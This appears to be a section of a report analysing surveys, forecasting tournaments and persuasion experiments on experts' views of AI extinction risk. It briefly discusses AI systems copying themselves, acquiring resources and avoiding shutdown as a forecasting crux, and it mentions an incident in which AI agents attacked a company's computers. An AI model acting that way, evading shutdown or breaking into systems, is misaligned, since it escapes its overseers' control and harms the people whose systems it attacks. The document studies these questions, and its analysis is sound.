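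MATS, a mentoring programme based mainly in Berkeley and London, has the largest record of outcomes. It pays fellows $6,400 a month for about 12 weeks, plus housing and meals. By late 2026, it counted more than 630 researchers who had taken part. MATS says 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

That figure doesn't measure how many careers the programme changed, because people who apply to MATS already want to work in AI safety. A better test would compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. If 80% of those accepted and 60% of those rejected ended up in the field, the programme would have raised the share by about 20 percentage points.

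It is just as hard to tell from grant records whether money changes what scientists believe. Tsimerman had published on extinction before he founded an institute, and Winer came to California because he feared it, so for both the belief came first. Gowers, by contrast, joined MAISI's advisory panel before he had thought hard about the risk. Others may take a grant because the mathematics is interesting and never come to fear extinction. Funders could learn more by asking applicants for their views before deciding on grants, then asking both successful and unsuccessful applicants again a year later.

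### What the Harvard summit recommended

Mathematics faculty need their departments' permission to spend a semester in California. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for flexible leave and joint appointments so that mathematicians can move between universities, companies, government and non-profit research organisations. Thirty-two mathematicians from academia, government and industry wrote the recommendations at a meeting on 22 and 23 October.

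Only the sixth of their ten main recommendations mentions AI safety. In it, they ask universities, companies and government agencies to build lasting partnerships "to advance discovery, human understanding, and AI safety", with mathematicians guiding the work. The others are about the profession, including how to train students and whom to credit for a result. Elsewhere in the report, they suggest that departments might let job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements, which shows how uncertain the participants were about what mathematicians will be doing in a few years.

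The ten recommendations don't mention extinction, and someone worried only about jobs could support them all. They are evidence that AI safety has become a respectable subject for a mathematics department, which is a much weaker claim than the Royal Society letter's claim of an emergency.

### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

These programmes are joining a network that took shape well before 2026. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes this network through a qualitative study of four settings where its members meet and produce ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

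They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruiting and research reinforce each other. They imagine, for example, a student who joins a campus society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. She takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

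Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, funded the community's organisations, researchers and media projects. The fund collapsed with his company, FTX, but the community carried on. Its organisations still share many funders. PIBBSS, for example, steers its residents towards funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which pays for MAISI, and from Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, which both back the Alignment Project.

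Because the community's members share funders and forums, their agreement, like the signatures on the Royal Society letter, is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers. This doesn't make them wrong, and most scientific fields have something similar. The study describes how the community works but doesn't follow individuals before and after they joined, so it can't show how many people changed their minds because of the forums or the money.

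Critics have used the study to support stronger claims. *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites it alongside an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the field has intellectual roots in eugenics, and concludes that such a field's neglect of racism is unsurprising. The study's findings about forums and funding networks can't show where the field's ideas came from, let alone whether an AI system could escape human control.

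One LessWrong reader complained that the main point was hard to find in the introduction to the study by Ahmed and colleagues. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts that a close community relying on trust and reputation may come to think alike, but objects that Ahmed and colleagues propose no standards for better research. The paper proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their methods, so that outsiders could challenge their claims.

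Winer has heard the complaint that Berkeley is an echo chamber, where people live together, work in the same building and make similar gloomy predictions. According to Antena 3, he answers that the people who understand the technology best are also the most frightened. That may be true of the people he meets, but many of them came to Berkeley because they were afraid of AI.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions outside universities, safety researchers avoided some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Bringing in 30 mathematics professors might restore some of those strengths, especially if they return to their universities and argue with colleagues who have never read AI safety forums. It would help less if all their next grants had to come from the same few funders.

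## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

Researchers have several times surveyed people who publish on AI to measure how common worry about AI is among experts. These surveys include mathematicians, physicists and biologists only if they also publish on AI.

### What 2,778 AI researchers answered in 2023

The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace, who wrote the 2022 list of counterarguments to the case for AI risk, has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 her team emailed everyone it could reach who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 of them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate at 15%.

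AI Impacts asked each respondent two questions that involved extinction. One was how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would be for humans. The other was how probable "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" is, and each person randomly received one of three versions of it.

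| What respondents estimated | Median answer | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% gave at least 10% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | Mean 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% gave at least 10% |

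The last row is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But mentioning loss of control seems to have doubled the median by making disaster easier to imagine.

The means are about three times the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

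Journalists and researchers often misreport these results. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls the 5% median a mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the 14.4% as extinction risk, although the question also covered disempowerment. Grace says in the FAQ that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. She suspects it is a small part, since some of them wrote about other outcomes in their comments. The figures are estimates of existential risk, and the same people might give a much lower number for extinction alone.

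### The round published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio describes the method in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, or 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

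On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined the three versions, it had 1,489 answers, spread as follows:

- 49% of respondents put the chance below 10%.
- 25% put it at 10% or more but below 25%.
- 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median on the general question doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points. Respondents tend to give round numbers, and few choose a figure between 5% and 10%, so the median stays at 5% until half of them answer 10% or more, then jumps. In 2023, at least 41% had already answered 10% or more on every version of the question, so a shift by roughly a tenth of respondents would have been enough to double the median. The rise is also no bigger than the one AI Impacts got in 2023 by changing the wording.

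These researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The share wanting a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%. Far more of them agreed about AI safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

More respondents were worried about misinformation and manipulation than about AI takeover. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

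These results were already 21 months old when they came out. When they answered, the respondents had not seen the disproof of the unit distance conjecture or heard of the Hugging Face attack. They also probably included too few people from frontier labs, which now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts recruits from.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (in Czech), Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50% and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. But Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says the group isn't representative because it includes too many safety staff.

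### How much the missing replies could matter

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 didn't reply. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) had already objected that, in the previous round, researchers who weren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey.

At least one critic declined to answer the 2023 survey because of its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

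The size of the problem depends on how much response rates differ between worried researchers, meaning those who put the risk at 10% or more, and the rest. Suppose a survey invites 20,000 researchers and 2,000 reply, of whom 1,020, or 51%, are worried. The table shows the response rate each group must have had to produce these replies, for different true shares of worried researchers among those invited.

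| True share who are worried | Worried researchers who replied | Other researchers who replied |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 5.4% |
| 25% | 20.4% | 6.5% |
| 40% | 12.8% | 8.2% |
| 51% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 8.5% | 12.3% |

The first row is hard to believe because half of all worried researchers would have had to reply, against about one in eighteen of the others. The third row is more plausible, since worried researchers would have needed to be only about one and a half times as likely to reply. Response rates do differ by that much between groups; in 2023, women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate. So the true share might well be 40% instead of 51%, or it might be higher than 51% if worried researchers were busier and so less likely to reply.

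AI Impacts has some evidence against a large bias. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the survey mentioned extinction. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everybody else, and they are unlikely to have taken part because of the subject. The check is good, although Grace, who reports it, is defending her own survey, and it can't detect unworried people who deleted the email after seeing who sent it.

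Responses look very different in a sample of people who were actually drawn by the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience taken before a Harvard event on the subject. On nearly the same question, their mean answer was 50.5% and their median was between 40% and 60%.

### When researchers name their own worries

In 2025 Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. The survey asked respondents to describe their concerns in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one, Portfolio reports.

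An open question doesn't prompt respondents to think of extinction, as Dietterich complained the AI Impacts survey did. The UCL sample is weaker, though. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the response rate was 4%, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations. Grace also complains that the UCL team chose its population by a method that outsiders can't check, excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and reported no attempt to measure who was missing. She is comparing a rival survey with her own, but low response rates and unclear selection are real faults.

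One headline, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), turns the result into something the UCL researchers didn't measure. A person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still name misinformation first, because it is happening now. Put side by side, the answers look like this:

| What researchers answered | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
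| Open question about their concerns (UCL) | Existential risk is the main one | 3% |
| How concerning is powerful AI with badly set goals? (AI Impacts, 2024) | Substantially or extremely | 46% |
| How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? (AI Impacts, 2024) | At least 10% | 51% |
| The same question (AI Impacts, 2024) | At least 25% | 26% |

The surveys differ in their samples as well as their questions, so wording doesn't explain the whole gap between 3% and 51%. A campaigner for either side could still mislead people by quoting a true figure from this table.

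Even the format for writing down a number can greatly affect the answer. Grace discusses a finding by Ezra Karger and colleagues, from the report on a forecasting tournament in 2023. When they showed some people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. A 5% estimate reduced by that factor would be about 1 in 20 million.

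Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean anything so small. She argues that someone who thought the risk was tiny would write 0% or 1%, and that nobody would write 50% by accident. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has turned up only once. Her argument is convincing for people who gave high numbers, but less so for those who wrote 1% or 5% as a polite way of saying "probably not, but who knows". A survey that gave each format to half its respondents could measure how many people did this.

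Forecasts of timing are just as unstable. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. Those whom AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated gave even odds by 2098. It is hard to see why such machines would need another 56 years to be able to do every job.

### Do people worry because they know more?

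For a 2025 survey on why experts disagree about p(doom), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their views and their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual name for Bostrom's point about self-preservation and gathering resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

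Experts who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so the numbers don't show that the others would worry too if they did the reading. Suppose that 20 of 100 experts are worried before they read anything, and that 12 of those 20 then look into the subject, but only 8 of the other 80 do. A survey would find that 60% of the well-read experts are worried, compared with 10% of the rest, even though reading hasn't changed anyone's mind.

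Friends and workplaces could also produce the pattern, since people who work with safety researchers will pick up both their vocabulary and their fears. Field was also partly measuring vocabulary. An expert may have thought that any system with ambitious goals would try to acquire resources, without knowing safety researchers' term for this idea.

In the much larger AI Impacts survey of 2023, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those given by researchers who had thought less about them. This is only weak evidence that thinking about the subject makes people more worried. The two results can both be right, because thinking a lot about a subject isn't the same as knowing the safety literature.

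Even if reading the literature did cause the worry, the literature could still be wrong. People who study any movement's literature closely tend to find it more persuasive than others do, partly because those who find it silly stop reading early.

### Forecasters and smaller polls

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly questions the same experts, along with superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-run predictions) and members of the public. Most of the questions will eventually have known answers, so the institute can check who was right. This is a big advantage over a one-off survey. A drawback is that people who agree to keep filling in long forecasts are probably unusual, and a response rate like the one AI Impacts reports would be a poor measure of how unusual they are.

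*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, that happened fourteen years before the deadline. This is consistent with the forecast, which allowed for any date up to 2040, but it suggests that the panel could have been bolder. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent.

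*Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI would do years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader replied that the summary had misreported the question. An expert who expects rapid progress may still think it will be safe.

In late spring 2026 the institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause the deaths of at least 10% of the world's people. This covers far more than extinction, since a war that killed 900 million people would count, so an expert's estimate for extinction alone must be lower than the number they give. The question also leaves out a future in which everyone survives under the permanent control of machines. A Bloomberg article that drew on the institute's polls, carried in Greek by Insider.gr, concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are disturbingly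 high.

Other studies have asked experts to compare risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from many countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see what the others said, and answer again. Seeing other people's answers helps participants catch their own mistakes, but it also makes their answers less independent, so the method is a poor way to find out how common an opinion was beforehand.

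In the most recent poll, the technology news site Cybernews questioned only 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (in Romanian), 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not plausible at all. Yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

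Nearly 40% of the 103 people polled wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop them. Both figures can be true if the rest of that majority wanted to stop them. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred a slower pace, but the difference is not good evidence of a shift. With 103 people, chance alone can move a share near 40% by nine or ten points, and the two polls used different questions and different ways of finding people.

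### Scientists outside AI

None of these surveys can tell us what share of mathematicians, physicists or biologists fear a catastrophe from AI.

Only one survey here is devoted to a group outside AI, national security experts. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published it on 2 September 2026 in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The respondents included former under secretaries in the US government and retired senior officers. There were 111 of them, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

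A majority of respondents thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. This finding combines how large they think the risk is with how much risk they would accept. A retired admiral who sees a 1% risk and would accept at most 1% counts towards the majority, while one who sees a 20% risk and would accept 25% does not. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey. That doesn't make the answers wrong, but it is a reason to check who was invited. The respondents are trained in weighing threats and are not scientists, so a number theorist might answer quite differently.

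A sound survey of mathematicians would start from a list that doesn't depend on their interest in AI, such as everyone who published in a set of general mathematics journals in the past two years. The invitation would be as vague as AI Impacts' was. Physicists and biologists, drawn from similar lists, would get the same questions. To estimate the share who give a particular answer to within about five percentage points, the organisers would need about 400 replies from each field. At a response rate of 15%, they would have to send about 2,700 invitations per field, which is manageable.

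They would also have to follow up with the people who didn't answer. Grace has suggested paying some researchers much more than the usual $50 to see what difference it makes. Suppose 400 of 2,700 mathematicians reply at first, and half of them are worried. The organisers then offer a large fee to 200 of the other 2,300, chosen at random, and 30% of those who accept are worried. If those who accept are typical of the 2,300 who didn't reply at first, the best estimate for all 2,700 is about 33%, well below the 50% among the first replies.

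The questions would need as much care as the sample. Extinction and permanent loss of control should have separate questions, each covering a stated period. Respondents should also estimate the danger from nuclear war and pandemics, so that general pessimism isn't mistaken for a view about AI. Questions about jobs and the future of mathematics should be separate too, and a random half of the sample should answer them before the questions about catastrophe, the rest after. Otherwise mathematicians' grief for their profession might affect their estimates of catastrophe without anyone being able to detect it.

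Finally, the organisers should survey the same people again about every six months. If mathematicians become more worried after an AI proves a famous theorem, and biologists don't, that would be good evidence that AI's results in mathematics are affecting mathematicians' views.

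## Experiments on whether arguments about AI risk change minds

Surveying mathematicians repeatedly would show when their views shifted, but not whether arguments had caused the shift. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of arguments more directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, led by the economist Ezra Karger. From June to October, the institute paid people who disagreed about threats to humanity to argue with each other. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

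Everyone first made forecasts alone. Experts and superforecasters then worked in separate teams, before the organisers mixed the two groups. In the last stage, each team could read another team's forecasts and reasons. Participants who wrote persuasive explanations could win prizes.

Forecasts about distant events, such as extinction by 2100, can't be checked for decades. For these questions, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, hoping to encourage honest and careful forecasts. Those who predicted these answers best also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and their higher scores may reflect how well they know each other, since they are a small group who often discuss forecasts.

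The table compares the medians. Most of them come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. A catastrophe meant that at least a tenth of humanity died within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
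|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% (nuclear experts) | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |

The two groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but in relative terms the superforecasters' estimates were almost as far below the nuclear experts' as below the AI experts'. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear war. So part of the disagreement was about how easily anything could wipe out humanity, and an argument about AI alone was unlikely to settle that.

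Some of the sceptics' arguments applied only to extinction. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and another doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down every jungle village. These are fair reasons to expect more than 5,000 survivors, but the survivors could still permanently lose control of their future.

The groups also disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive, but this explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human workers cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without the assumption. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. The experts' median was therefore six times the superforecasters' with the assumption and about nine times without it. These ratios are rough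 because only 23 AI experts answered and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

### Why so few people moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory prescribes, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when they won't be embarrassed by any result in their lifetimes. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

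Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more mundane explanations. One said he waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten what he had been thinking. Another said he had never changed his mind much in a comment thread and wanted to talk to people on calls. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts with no previous stake in the subject might have been easier to persuade in either direction.

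The two sides agreed more about what to do. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% can still think the world spends too little on reducing it. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

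| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each outcome was two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But all four happened because AI improved quickly in general, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one outcome alone. They are also evidence about how fast AI improves, not about whether it is dangerous.

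The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts tended to expect rapid change, which made them less accurate on climate technology. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The institute found no meaningful link between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk. The participants' track records so far therefore give us little help in deciding whose extinction estimate to believe.

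### Opponents who worked together

In 2023 the institute tried a smaller format called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people whose estimates of the danger were far apart. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Each spent tens of hours reading, writing and talking, partly on video calls. At least one tournament participant had wished for such calls.

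A group concerned about AI risk and a group of sceptics forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Both sides could summarise their opponents' case well, so misunderstanding did not explain their disagreement.

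The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds and would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer to a top crux would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point on average.

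One reason is that a consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% gives METR a 5% chance of finding such abilities. That sceptic cannot consistently plan to go above 2.4% if METR does find them, because 5% of 2.4% is already 0.12%. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need to see something they had thought had at most a 0.6% chance of happening, and events that surprising are hard to list in advance.

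The cruxes had another weakness. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides expect much the same world in 2030 and that world arrives, they still won't know who is right about 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) later tested a way to find more informative questions, in which experts map out how each possible event would change the chance of the next.

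The disagreement shrank when participants looked further ahead. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. The question covered much more than extinction, so these figures are not directly comparable with 0.12%, but they suggest that many sceptics doubted that AI would become dangerous soon more than they doubted that it ever could. If so, rapid progress in AI ought to worry them.

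### What 2026 might have changed

Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither they nor the 22 people in the later project had seen an AI system disprove a famous conjecture or a group of agents attack another company. The two studies show that arguments did little to change well-informed people's minds before such events, but not what the same arguments would do now. Gowers, for example, was more receptive to Yudkowsky's case in autumn 2026 than he had been in January 2025.

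The Hugging Face attack resembles the METR crux but does not settle it, because breaking into a company's computers does not show that agents could keep copies of themselves running, pay for the machines and evade attempts to switch them off. The institute could learn a good deal by asking the same 22 people for new estimates and which events had changed them. If a sceptic's estimate rose from 0.12% to 5% after 2026, that would show that the earlier deadlock was partly about missing evidence, whereas a sceptic who rose only to 0.5% would be hard to persuade with anything short of a catastrophe.

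### One passage, or one evening

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), included an experiment with short readings. A computer assigned each expert at random to one of four texts:

- a summary of the fears about misaligned AI by Stuart Russell
- a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly concerned with fields other than AI
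- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention existential risk and served as the baseline

The design addresses the right question, but it splits 111 people into groups of about 28, which is too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. The texts also differ in author, subject and style. If Russell's readers became more worried than Aschenbrenner's, the reason could be Russell's reputation, his argument or his calmer tone.

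Views shifted much more after a whole evening on the subject. At Harvard on 11 March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event consisted of a talk, a conversation between two sides and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. People who had known less about the subject changed their views more.

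The question was about the risk if AI development continues unimpeded, so someone who expects governments to intervene could answer 70% but have a much lower overall p(doom). There was also no comparison group. It is hard to think what else could have raised the median by 20 points in one evening, but some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The audience was unusually worried to begin with, and sceptical physicists might have reacted quite differently.

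### The distraction objection

Many critics think warnings about extinction do harm even if they persuade people, because they draw attention away from damage that AI is already causing. Scientific American lists discrimination, privacy and labour rights among the problems that critics think society neglects. A writer in The Wire Science asks why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and argues that people who profit from AI sacrifice much less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm they already cause.

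The objection combines several claims, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| People who hear about extinction care less about present harms | Experiments on individuals |
| Journalists give present harms less space | Counts of news stories over time |
| Funders move money away from present harms | Records of grants |
| Lawmakers spend their limited time on distant risks | Records of hearings, bills and enforcement |
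| Companies use extinction talk to avoid regulation | Lobbying records and internal documents |

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They registered their plans beforehand, which prevents researchers from choosing the most favourable analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various AI risks.

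The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. People were also much more concerned about present harms than about existential risk. Hoes does not seem to have wanted to defend those who warn of catastrophe, since she announced the result by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom" in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

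How much a finding of no effect shows depends on how small an effect the experiment could detect. If each of the three experiments had 3,600 participants in four equal groups, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be about 0.09 standard deviations. On a five-point scale where the standard deviation is about one point, the experiments would almost certainly have detected a fall of 0.2 points but could easily have missed a fall of 0.05. So the result is strong evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, at least just after they read a headline.

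The survey answers are much weaker evidence about institutions, because respondents can say they are very concerned about everything, while a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to leave something out. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That wording is fair, because it leaves open the possibility that such discussion sometimes does.

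The remaining claims have to be tested with funding and legislative records rather than headlines. Researchers could check whether a foundation that began funding work on extinction cut its grants for work on discrimination or found new money. They could also check whether bills about present harms stalled when lawmakers took up extinction. Harford's worry that AI distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics is a separate one, and Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to test it.

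### Which messages work, and at what

Campaigners' more practical complaint is that talking about extinction doesn't get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find extinction stories unrelated to their own lives. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work, though this would not obviously bias them against extinction.

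Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. A headline about extinction can make people more afraid of extinction but increase their support for new laws less than a message about jobs does. People can also believe extinction is likely without making AI a priority. In a poll of American voters described by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, about a quarter thought extinction from AI likely but didn't count AI among their two most important issues.

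The difference between fear and support for action also showed up in an experiment on 1,200 Americans that compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk from AI. Fearful messages raised people's sense of danger most, while hopeful ones increased support for regulation most, partly because they made people think regulation could work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, so the most persuasive message may depend on the policy being proposed. In a smaller pilot, *Effective AI Outreach*, short explanations of AI risk increased both concern and support for regulation, but it had only 100 participants and its author wanted more such outreach.

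Describing an actual incident may persuade people more than appealing to either emotion. The consultancy Engagious changed its script between two rounds of focus groups (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). The first script referred to Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants regarded the future dangers as conjecture. The second told the story of the Hugging Face attack instead. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

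That fits the Royal Society mathematicians' own account that events made other people's warnings more credible to them. But focus groups are small, and the moderator can influence them. Engagious also removed the three billionaire executives and added the attack at the same time, so people may have been responding to the attack, or they may simply have preferred not to hear from the executives.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

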